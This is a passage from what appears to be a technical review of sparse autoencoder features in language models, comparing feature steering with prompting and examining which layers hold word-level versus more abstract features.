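A label search for "hair" could easily miss this feature, as with the "John" neuron in Llama, but one can search the feature directions instead. The matrix that produces token scores has one vector for each token, and multiplying the vector for "hair" by every feature direction in Gemma 2 2B's smaller SAEs takes about a billion multiplications. The features with the highest results are candidates for steering, regardless of their labels. Computing an output score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor, so scoring all 16,384 features in a layer would take more than a day, while scoring a shortlist of 100 takes about ten minutes.

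### SAEs, prompts and simpler directions

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with other ways of making a model write about a concept. They took 500 feature labels from each of four layers (10 and 20 in Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B). They steered the chat versions of these models while the models answered ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives a score of 0.

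For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 factors, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others. They had 144 labelled examples per concept for the methods that need them:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
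| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen by examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction to both detect and induce the concept. The difference in means uses the same subtraction as an example test, but applies it to the whole activation vector instead of a single feature. Both methods beat SAE features at every layer, and prompting beat every other method in the table.

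All the methods that add a direction did better at the earlier layer of each pair, though the differences for the linear probe were tiny. The earlier layers, at roughly 40% and 50% depth, therefore seem to be better places to add a direction than the later ones, at about 75% to 80%. Each layer's concepts come from its own SAE, but the later layers' concepts are unlikely to have been harder. Prompting does not depend on a layer, and it did about equally well on both layers' concepts for each model.

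The table also shows that a good detector can be a poor tool for steering. Linear probes were among the best detection methods Wu and colleagues tested, scoring a text with the concept above one without it at least 93% of the time. At layer 20 of the 9B model, choosing SAE features by an example test instead of by label raised the SAE rate from 63% to 92%, but the steering score stayed about the same (0.191 by label, 0.186 by example test). Users who want to induce a concept therefore gain little by choosing the feature that best separates their texts.

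Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly in AxBench partly because many of the chosen features could not steer the model. When they repeated the test on the 9B model without features whose output score was below 0.1, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered scores with those reported by Wu and colleagues, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. They attribute that difference to different instructions or an unstable judge.

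Each concept in AxBench comes with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept. The filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the published scores for the other methods cover all 500. The filter would not help a user whose concept was removed.

Filtering also put layer 20 ahead of layer 31, even though high output scores are more common late in the model. A middle layer may have fewer features that can steer the model, but they may work better than those in later layers. The difference is too small to establish this, particularly because the concepts again differed between the two layers.

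### Selecting features by next-token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more accurate labels are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They used detection to score the labels and the AxBench method to score steering.

The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, which means that for two SAEs picked at random, the one with better labels also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active per token, and disappeared in those with 500 or more. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE.

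Wang, Hu and colleagues also proposed a new way to select features, based on how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token. They take the probability of the most likely next token after a neutral opening, amplify one feature and take the probability of whichever token is now the most likely:

$$\Delta C = \ln p_{\text{before}} - \ln p_{\text{after}}$$

The result is −1.39 if the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and +1.39 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The researchers select features with large changes in either direction, since a feature with no effect on the prediction is unlikely to steer anything. Unlike the output score, this measure does not depend on a token list, so it could find features that change the style of a text. But it does not show what the change is, so a feature that makes the model print commas would score highly.

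They report that this selection improved steering by 52.52% on average over selection by output score. Their average scores for each model suggest a smaller gain:

| Model and layer | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence | Gain over output score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 17 | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 37% |
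| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 | 13% |

The mean of these three gains is 30%. The larger figure may be an average over individual SAEs, where a few large percentage gains from low starting points can raise the average a lot. Some of the gain is also probably luck. For each SAE, the researchers formed several groups of features, some with only one to five features, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best. Choosing the best group this way tends to overstate how well it steers, just as choosing the best of 26 layers tends to overstate how good that layer is.

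After selection, the correlation between label accuracy and steering fell to about −0.07, and Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the link disappears for the best steering features. However, this correlation uses the percentage improvement from selection instead of the steering score itself. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so this correlation is not directly comparable to the earlier one.

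The study used only one layer per model, near the middle, so it does not compare layers. Its measure would be easy to apply to every layer because it needs only two short model runs per feature, and the run without steering is the same for every feature.

### Is the best layer for reading also the best for steering?

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering layer by layer in three models that accept text, sound and images. They built directions for emotions such as joy from average activations instead of using SAEs, and scaled each addition to 12% of the activation vector's length so that the layers were comparable. A separate classifier measured the emotion in the generated text.

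| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (100% depth) | 20 (74%) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding the joy direction at layer 18 raised the average probability of joy by 0.15. Adding it at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. The paper's headline 26-fold difference compares adding the direction at four layers at once with adding it at layer 27 alone. The difference between layer 18 alone and layer 27 alone is about sevenfold.

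Wang, Dang and colleagues attribute this to where in the network the output word is determined. When they applied the logit lens to each layer's activations, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, after ranking around 10,000th in earlier layers. Steering worked best a few layers before that, where the emotion was already readable but the output words were not yet determined. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer can process a change made there.

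The gap between the best layers for reading and steering matters less in practice than it appears to in the table. Reading accuracy in Qwen2.5-Omni had reached 95% of its peak by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so a user could do both there with little loss of reading accuracy. The reading test was also unusual because the researchers trained probes on sounds and images and tested them on text. Probes trained and tested on text could peak at other layers.

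Three models are weak evidence for the researchers' claim that the steering zone, from 48% to 74% depth, is an architectural invariant. Three layers picked at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. The location of MiniCPM-o's peak is also doubtful, because adding the joy direction at four of its layers had no significant effect.

Other work suggests that the best layer depends on what one wants to change. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) finds that the best layers for switching a model's output language vary with the model, its size, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) relates steering at each layer of Gemma 2 2B to how accurately the logit lens can read the concept there. The lens's accuracy peaked at layers 23 and 24 for four of five groups of concepts, much later than the zone that Wang,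 Dang and colleagues found.

Steering at late layers makes sense when the goal is a particular next token. Galeone and colleagues wanted Gemma 2 2B to stop wrapping its JSON output in code-block markers, which depends on the first token it generates. They took the difference between the token vectors for an opening brace and the marker, and added it at layers 20 to 25. With enough strength, this removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. An emotion or a topic has to influence many words, so steering in the middle of the model makes more sense because the remaining layers have more chance to work the change into the text.

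But a feature at a late layer cannot always steer the model. The feature for invented names was at layer 22, within the range where the JSON direction worked. It indicated that the model did not recognise a name, but whether the model refused did not seem to depend on it.

### One concept, two users

Suppose two people use Gemma 2 2B and are both interested in cooking. The first runs a forum and wants to flag posts about food. The second writes stories with the model and wants food to turn up in them more often. These invented results show what they might find, with steering scores on the AxBench scale:

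| Layer | Accuracy of the best detector | Steering score of that detector | Best steering score of any candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 17 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 23 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The first user needs only the accuracy column and can choose layer 12 or 17, since a one-point difference could easily be chance. The best detector at layer 12 fires throughout recipes and restaurant reviews.

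The second user should choose layer 17 and a different feature, one that fires on phrases such as "a bowl of" and promotes words like "soup" and "rice". This feature would be a bad detector because it doesn't fire on most of a recipe. Copying the first user's feature would have given the second user a score of 0.15. Choosing a better feature in the first user's layer raises the score to 0.45, and moving to layer 17 raises it to 0.60.

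To find such a feature, the second user could take a few food words and list the 20 features in each layer whose directions most promote those words. Computing output scores for all 520 candidates would take under an hour. The user would then generate text with the best few, because a feature that just makes the model repeat "soup" can also have a high output score. Testing 15 features with 10 prompts and 14 steering factors each means judging 2,100 texts.

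A concept without characteristic words, such as sarcasm, can't be tested with a list like the one of food words. The user would have to shortlist features by their labels, their activations or their effect on confidence, and rely more on the generated texts. In either case, a prompt is worth trying first, because it doesn't require choosing a layer and because, in AxBench, asking for the concept worked about four to eight times as well as the labelled SAE feature.

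## What features at each depth respond to

Several groups have sorted features by depth, and their results support only part of one ConceptViz participant's claim that lower layers detect concrete patterns and higher layers capture abstract concepts. If the claim were right, choosing a layer would be easy, because a user could search the early layers for features about plants and the late ones for features about justice. The claim also conflates two meanings of "concrete".

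### Concrete concepts and low-level features

A concept is concrete if it names something people can perceive. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, give "cat" and "table" as examples, and contrast them with "justice" and "adventure", which have nothing in particular to point at. Whether a feature is low-level is a separate matter. A low-level feature responds to particular tokens or surface patterns, while an abstract feature responds to a meaning across different wordings. Either kind of concept can have either kind of feature, as these invented examples show:

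| Concept | Low-level feature | Abstract feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant (concrete) | Fires on the word "plant", including in "power plant" | Fires on oaks, ferns and seedlings |
| Justice (abstract) | Fires on the word "justice", including in "Justice Department" | Fires on fair trials, wrongful convictions and equal pay |

The plant feature that the ConceptViz user found at layer 4 was mostly low-level, so it says nothing about where the model represents vegetation.

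The participant's remark is ambiguous because "concrete patterns" describes a kind of feature, while "abstract concepts" describes a kind of concept. It could mean that abstract features appear in later layers than low-level ones, or that features for abstract concepts such as justice appear in later layers than features for concrete ones such as plants. Either could be true without the other. If only the first is true, a user who wants a feature that responds to vegetation, rather than to the word "plant", should not start with the early layers.

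### Where the idea comes from

Before the current SAE collections, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) described a transformer's activations as sums of learned directions, much as an SAE does. It reported a hierarchy in which some directions separated the senses of an ambiguous word, some responded to sentence-level patterns, and some responded to dependencies between distant words.

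In the same year, Geva and colleagues studied individual feed-forward neurons in a 16-layer language model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. People read the texts that activated each neuron most and wrote down what they had in common. In the lower layers, the texts often shared something shallow, such as the last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic. Both papers describe kinds of pattern, and neither shows that concrete concepts appear in earlier layers than abstract ones.

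### Features for a single word

The most low-level feature one can easily define fires on one word and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, counted such features at every layer of six models. For GPT-2 Small, they looked at the 20 tokens on which each feature fires most strongly. They measured how far the strongest activation, $v_1$, stands out from the second strongest, $v_2$:

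$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Activations of 10 and 6 give a gap of 0.4. A feature passed if its gap was at least 0.3, at least 12 of the 20 tokens were forms of the same word, and that word was complete rather than a fragment.

In GPT-2 Small, 364 features passed, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0. Layer 1 had 17, and no later layer had more than four. The layer 0 features include one for "triangle" and one for "sovereign". Sovereignty is an abstract concept, but its feature is just as low-level as the one for triangles.

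This is good evidence that complete-word features are concentrated at the start of GPT-2 Small. But the 331 in layer 0 are only 1.35% of its 24,576 features, so the result does not show that the layer consists mainly of them. The total also depends heavily on the definition, rising from 364 to 4,227 without the complete-word condition.

Cho and colleagues used a different test to count features in the Gemma models. They compared each feature's direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. A feature passed if its best match had a cosine similarity above 0.2 and stood out from the second-best match more clearly than for 99% of the features in its layer. They applied the test to Google's SAEs and to an independent developer's set, which uses BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of active features per token.

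| Model | SAEs | Single-token features | Where they are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | Independent | 364 | 91% in layer 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 2,626 | Most numerous in layers 1 to 4, but no layer has more than 6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 4,574 | Most numerous in layers 5 to 9, which have 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 3,206 | Spread fairly evenly from layer 5 onwards |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 2,265 | 54% in layers 17 to 24 |

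The share reaches 91% in one layer of GPT-2 Small but at most 6% in any layer of Gemma 2 2B, a gap that the test for Gemma makes almost inevitable. The test can select only 164 of a layer's 16,384 features, or about 1%. With 2,626 features in total, no layer could have much more than 6% of them, however many word features it really contained.

Comparing the two sets of SAEs for the same Gemma model is safer, though the BatchTopK SAEs are twice as wide. In Gemma 3 1B, more than half of the BatchTopK single-token features are in layers 17 to 24. With Google's SAEs, the same eight layers have 32%, close to their share of the model's 26 layers. The model is the same, so the SAEs must account for the difference. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues' BatchTopK counts peak at layers 5 to 9, roughly 20% to 35% of the way through, although they also write that BatchTopK features gather in that model's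 later layers.

Studying only one SAE suite can therefore mislead researchers about the model. Someone using the BatchTopK suite for Gemma 3 1B might conclude that the model identifies words late, but this pattern doesn't appear in Google's suite.

### What happens without a word feature

Cho and colleagues also tested what these features do by subtracting each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active and measuring the change in the model's score for the feature's token. They did the same with random features of similar strength. Removing single-token features lowered the token's score significantly more than removing random ones in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE suite.

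With Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score about 13 times as much as removing one in the first quarter. With BatchTopK SAEs, it lowered the score about 30 times as much. Removing early features disrupted the layers that followed about 7 times as much as removing late ones with Google's SAEs, and about 16 times as much with BatchTopK.

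So a word feature in an early layer mostly provides information to later layers, while one in a late layer acts more directly on the output. Arad and colleagues saw a similar division in their input and output scores. Cho and colleagues' direction test can't separate the two roles in Gemma, because Gemma models use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. The "hair" feature at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, which promotes "hair" but fires on other tokens, could well pass the test. Some of the late single-token features may therefore promote a word rather than recognise it. They are still tied to a particular word, so they don't fit the idea that late layers contain only abstract features.

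The SAE also affects how important a feature appears. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, both suites have a feature for "al", as in "et al." Removing it lowered the token's score by 0.38 with Google's SAE and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. Results from the two suites were more similar for specialised tokens. Removing a feature disrupted nearly the same number of later layers in both suites for 93% of the matched features for code and mathematics, compared with 29% of those for function words such as prepositions.

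Cho and colleagues contrast Google's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models most strongly with Llama Scope, a suite of SAEs for Llama models. When they removed a Llama Scope feature, the token's rank at that layer stayed within twice its original value 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 62% to 71% for the Gemma 2 SAEs. They attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained, but they tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, so differences between the language models could also explain it.

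### From word endings to metaphor

A search for single-token features misses more complex ones. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range by sorting SAE features by the linguistic phenomenon they respond to. They chose 145 phenomena in English and Chinese, from past tense to politeness. For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and minimally edited each sentence to remove it, for example by replacing "is eaten" with "eats".

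They then looked for matching features in the SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A good feature should come on when the phenomenon is added and go off when it is removed. Jing and colleagues estimated the probability of each and combined the two:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \, P_{\text{on}} \, P_{\text{off}}}{P_{\text{on}} + P_{\text{off}}}$$

A feature that is active on 90% of the examples that contain the concept but inactive on only 30% of those that don't scores 0.45. The negative examples in this test are unusually well matched to the positive ones, so a feature for a sentence's topic should score poorly.

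To see how the phenomena are distributed over the layers, they ran 50 other English sentences through the model and ranked the phenomena at each layer by how often and how strongly their features fired. They grouped the layers into four stages:

| Layers | Main content, according to Jing and colleagues | Examples from the ten highest-ranked phenomena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | Word forms and basic syntax | Past tense, plural nouns, passive voice |
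| 3–8 | Complex syntax and early signs of pragmatics | Relative clauses, cleft sentences, metaphor |
| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | Tag questions, turn taking, politeness |
| 17–31 | Deep semantics and rhetoric | Personification, metaphor, politeness |

This fits the idea that features become more abstract with depth, but the stages overlap. Metaphor is in the top ten at layers 3 to 8 and again at layers 17 to 31. Politeness and euphemism appear in both of the last two stages. Some early metaphor features may respond to stock phrases such as "a heart of stone", which a model could recognise from the words alone. With only 50 sentences, a few unusual ones could also change which phenomena are in the top ten.

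Low-level phenomena that drop out of the top ten in late layers are still represented there. The average peak activation of features for English word forms rose from 0.03 at layer 0 to 1.89 at layer 30, close to the 2.01 for semantic features. All four kinds of feature that Jing and colleagues studied became stronger with depth, so the rise does not mean that late layers specialise in word endings.

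Two smaller experiments in *LinguaLens* are more informative about meaning. In one, a pronoun referring to an apple activated the features for "apple" at layer 15 but not at layer 6. The other used "fire" as a metaphor for the sun, without mentioning the sun. At layer 6 the fire feature was active and the sun feature was not. At layer 15 the fire feature was weaker and the sun feature was active.

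Between layers 6 and 15, the feature stops depending on the word itself. The concept does not become less concrete, since apples and the sun are both concrete. A user who wanted to find every reference to apples, including pronouns, would do better at layer 15 than at layer 6. These are single examples, though, and Jing and colleagues do not report how often pronouns activate the right feature across a larger set of sentences.

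### Features for one language or many

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found that features tied to a single language tended to appear in later layers than features shared by many languages. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if features kept getting more abstract up to the last layer. The researchers ran texts in 15 languages through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and used SAEs trained on the outputs of its feed-forward blocks.

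They counted a feature as specific to a language if it passed three conditions:

- It was active on more than 10% of the tokens in that language.
- It was active in at least 98% of the texts in that language.
- No other language activated it even half as often.

Of about two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle and late layers. Features shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, but those shared by nine to 15 were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Andrylie and colleagues found a similar pattern for language-specific features in two Gemma 2 models.

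*LinguaLens* supports the same conclusion. For 24 phenomena found in both English and Chinese, Jing and colleagues measured how many of the English features were also used for Chinese. The overlap was higher in the first 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B than in the last 16.

These results are weaker evidence about concepts such as plants. A feature that fires on over a tenth of all Italian tokens is closer to a detector for Italian than to a feature for a particular topic. Features shared by 15 languages may respond to numbers or punctuation, which takes little abstraction. The SAEs also decompose only what each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, whereas most of the SAEs discussed so far decompose the whole stream. An SAE on the residual stream could find shared features in late layers that much earlier layers added.

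Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that features become steadily more abstract with depth. Someone who wants a feature that responds to plants in both Italian and Korean should probably test the middle layers before the late ones.

### Features for concrete and abstract nouns

All of these studies compare kinds of feature rather than concepts, so they can't show whether abstract concepts have features in later layers than concrete ones do. *The Grounding Gap* comes closest to comparing concepts, though its main subject is how language models explain abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to list properties of words such as "justice" and compared the kinds of properties with those people give. No model's answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while the answers of different groups of people correlated with each other above 0.9. The models gave more word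 associations than people did and fewer properties related to emotions and inner states.

The researchers then looked for SAE features connected to different kinds of meaning in two Gemma 3 models. They used 425 nouns:

- 110 connected with the senses or the body
- 101 connected with inner states
- 102 connected with social life
- 112 with low ratings for concreteness

For each noun, Gemini wrote ten sentences that ended with the noun and made it easy to guess. Chlapanis and colleagues removed the noun and recorded which features were active on the last remaining token. For example, one sentence about a forgotten birthday stops at "they have planned a", just before "surprise". They counted a feature as active for a noun if its median activation over the ten sentences was above zero.

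In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, relatively few features were active for any noun before layers 15 to 17. The number was about 1,500 at layer 17 and about 3,500 at layer 24, then stayed level. The number of features active for at least five nouns from one group rose slightly after layer 15, then hardly changed until it jumped at the last layer. The researchers suggest that these broader features reflect the theme of the sentence, while the more specific ones are involved in choosing the next word.

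These counts combine all four groups of nouns, so they don't show whether features for "table" appear earlier than features for "justice". They also concern a word the model is about to write, which it has to compute first, whereas a word it is reading is available from layer 0. The late rise would therefore be expected for both concrete and abstract nouns.

Chlapanis and colleagues compared feature activations with people's ratings of 751 nouns on dimensions such as taste, emotion and time. In Gemma 3 4B, a feature for food at layer 22 correlated at 0.58 with sensory ratings, and a feature for emotional states at layer 29 correlated at 0.65 with ratings for inner states. Layer 22 also had a feature for family relations. Food is a very concrete concept, yet the food feature is about 65% of the way through the model.

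The order of these layers is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the researchers chose examples that readers could look up on Neuronpedia. It had only four of the model's layers, and the researchers' best features were often in other layers. The food feature shows that a concrete concept can have a feature late in the model, but not that layer 22 is the best layer for food or that emotions generally come later.

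A better test would take several hundred nouns that people have rated for concreteness and find the layer where a feature best tracks each noun's concept. The texts would have to include passages that express the concept without using the noun, because otherwise a token feature at layer 0 could score best for both "plant" and "justice". The test would also need to compare concrete and abstract nouns that are equally common, since SAEs are more likely to have features for concepts that appear often. If the best layer were still later for less concrete nouns, that would support the claim about concepts.

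### Feature types and relevance to the next token

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, compared feature types with layers in another way. They trained one SAE on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using for each token the layer most relevant to predicting the next one. GPT-4o sorted 100 of the resulting features into four types, and the researchers recorded which layers had been selected for the tokens that activated each feature most strongly. The last row of this table gives the shares for all tokens, added up from the layer-by-layer figures in *ScopeSAE*:

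| Feature type | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A meaning shared by different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Context, discourse or relations | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Token-level, syntactic or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |
| All tokens | 36.6% | 26.1% | 37.3% |

These results are almost the reverse of the simple claim. Features for meaning and context came mostly from the earliest layers in the range, while token-level features were the most spread out, with 40.1% of their selections coming from the deepest layers.

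The table's decimals overstate its precision, because each feature tends to come from a single layer. For 87 of the 100 features, every selection came from the same layer. The precision of each row therefore depends more on its number of features than on its number of tokens. When Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's sorting with people's on 100 features, GPT-4o put only 6 in the context type and 23 in the token-level type. If the table has similar numbers, moving one context feature from layer 3 to layer 11 would change the context row by about 17 percentage points.

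The token-level row is also close to the row for all tokens. With about 23 features, its shares have a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the 40.1% is not evidence that token-level features tend towards deep layers, and they may not tend towards any depth. The result for meaning features is more reliable, because there are probably nearly 40 of them and 74.7% is about twice the overall share for layers 3 to 5.

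Some of those features may be less abstract than their type suggests. One feature that GPT-4o sorted under shared meanings is about imposing or enforcing rules, and 41 of its 42 selections came from layer 3. It fires on "enforce", but most of its listed words are forms of "impose", and it fires on forms of "impose" in all three of its printed examples. A feature for comparisons, sorted under context, was always selected from layer 3 and fires on "than" in all three of its printed examples. A model can recognise such words without combining much information from the rest of the sentence.

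Features of the same type can also come from very different layers. A feature for "act" and its variants always came from layer 3, while a feature for "free" always came from layer 11. Each responds to a single word family, so a user could not have chosen the right layer from the type alone.

Zeng and colleagues rightly do not present the table as evidence against the usual view of what layers encode, because they selected layers by their relevance to the next token. A layer can represent vegetation very clearly without mattering most for the next token. The range also excludes layers 0 to 2, where the GPT-2 results suggest many word features would be.

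### What remains of the claim

Through roughly the first half of a model, features become less tied to single words. Single-word features are concentrated at the start of GPT-2 Small, and by the middle of Llama 3.1 8B a feature for apples can fire on a pronoun. Heap and colleagues likewise found that features in a trained model became less tied to single tokens with depth. Late layers, however, have many features tied to a particular output word or language. How many of these a user sees depends partly on the SAE.

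There is no good evidence for the claim about concepts. The food feature at layer 22 and the "sovereign" feature at layer 0 show the opposite pattern, although two examples can't rule out a weak tendency.

When choosing a layer, the kind of feature a user wants matters more than how concrete the concept is. A user can start with the first few layers to detect the word "plant", or with the later ones to make the model write it. For a feature that represents a concept, whether concrete like vegetation or abstract like justice, the user should start near the middle.

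## Why abstraction changes with depth

The catalogues of SAE features suggest that features become less tied to single words through the first half of a model and more tied to output words near the end. We would expect this from how a transformer works. Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is and, in older models such as GPT-2, on its position. Only attention can add information from other words, so a meaning that depends on context cannot appear before the first attention step. Later layers can then build on what earlier ones have computed. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, so the final layers have to turn meanings back into words.

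### "Plant" at three depths

In "The plant closed and 400 workers lost their jobs", the plant is almost certainly a factory. A model that predicts the next token attends only to earlier ones, however, so the vector at "plant" can draw on nothing but "The plant". It stays ambiguous at every layer, and the model can work out the factory meaning only at a later token. This table illustrates what the vectors might contain and does not come from a measurement:

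| Token | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "plant" | The word "plant" | A plant of either kind | Likely next words, such as "is" or "was" |
| "closed" | The word "closed", with "plant" just before it | A business shutting down, so probably a factory | Likely next words, such as "in" or "and" |
| "workers" | The word "workers", with a number before it | A factory closure that affects its staff | Likely next words, such as "were" or "lost" |

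In the sentence "400 workers lost their jobs when the plant closed", the context comes before "plant", so a middle layer could represent a factory at that word.

Word order matters when testing with example sentences. Someone who looks for a factory feature using the first sentence but records activations only at "plant" will find nothing at any layer. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the sentence avoids this problem.

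### Putting words together

The model often has to assemble a word first, because tokenizers split many words into pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this step with words that Llama 2 7B's tokenizer normally keeps as one token. They split each word in two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model puts the word back together, the vector at the second piece should end up close to the vector for the intact word. They compared the two vectors at layer 30 of 32.

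Splitting the word into pieces worked well for "poor" but badly for "error", which was split into "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter ran the model on both words and copied activations at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, a technique called activation patching. Copying anything from layer 0 had no effect, because the vector at "or" did not yet contain information about the first piece. Over about 6,400 such pairs, copying the output of layer 1's attention block closed 53% of the gap between the runs. The same kind of swap between ordinary phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only about 6%.

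For pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the second.

Twelve models from eight families did most of this assembly of tokens into words within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. A user searching for a concept with a long or unusual name is therefore unlikely to find a feature for the whole name in the first layer. The experiment covered only words that also exist as single tokens, so rarer names may need more layers.

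### Words with two meanings

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) examines where models separate the senses of a word by comparing its vectors in two sentences, such as one about a mouse in a kitchen and one about a wireless mouse. The study used 156 to 167 pairs with unrelated senses and 86 to 94 with related senses, depending on the model. The table gives the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) for unrelated senses, with means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

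| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers of all three models. Scott and colleagues chose the boundaries between the groups after seeing early results, which could make the pattern look clearer than it is.

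The distances also reflect differences between the sentences other than word sense. One test sentence begins "The bank of the river", where only "The" comes before "bank", so the vector at "bank" cannot yet contain the river sense. The control compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These distances were much smaller, with a median of 0.22 in Llama's middle layers. This rules out word order as the explanation, but a better control would use the same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

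Scott and colleagues also swapped the word's vector between the two sentences and checked how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched the other sentence's. In Llama, about 30% matched after a swap in the early layers, 75% in the middle layers and 95% in the late layers. The late figure is almost inevitable, since few layers remain that could change the prediction. The 75% match is more informative because it shows that by layers 7 to 16, the vector already contains most of what makes the two predictions differ.

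Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ran 1,112 pairs of sentences through GPT-2 Small. Both sentences in a pair contained the same word, used in the same sense in half of the pairs and in different senses in the other half. They checked whether the word's most active SAE feature was the same in both sentences. Different senses had different top features more often from about layer 6 of 12 onwards than in earlier layers. At layer 4, SAEs trained on the attention output separated senses more often than SAEs trained on the residual stream or the feed-forward output, which fits the idea that attention brings in the context.

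The layer-by-layer result covers only the pairs with different senses, though. Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE whose features fired at random would score almost perfectly on those pairs. Later layers could therefore score better just because their features are less consistent.

### From grammar to reference

The idea that models process language in stages is older than current SAEs. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained probes for eight linguistic tasks on Google's BERT. Each probe used a weighted mixture of all the layers, and the researchers treated the weighted average layer as the location of the information. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, the roles of participants in an event and, last, which expressions refer to the same thing.

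Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole model. For some meaning-related tasks, the weights were close to equal for every layer. A search for a concept may therefore find many acceptable layers and no clear best one.

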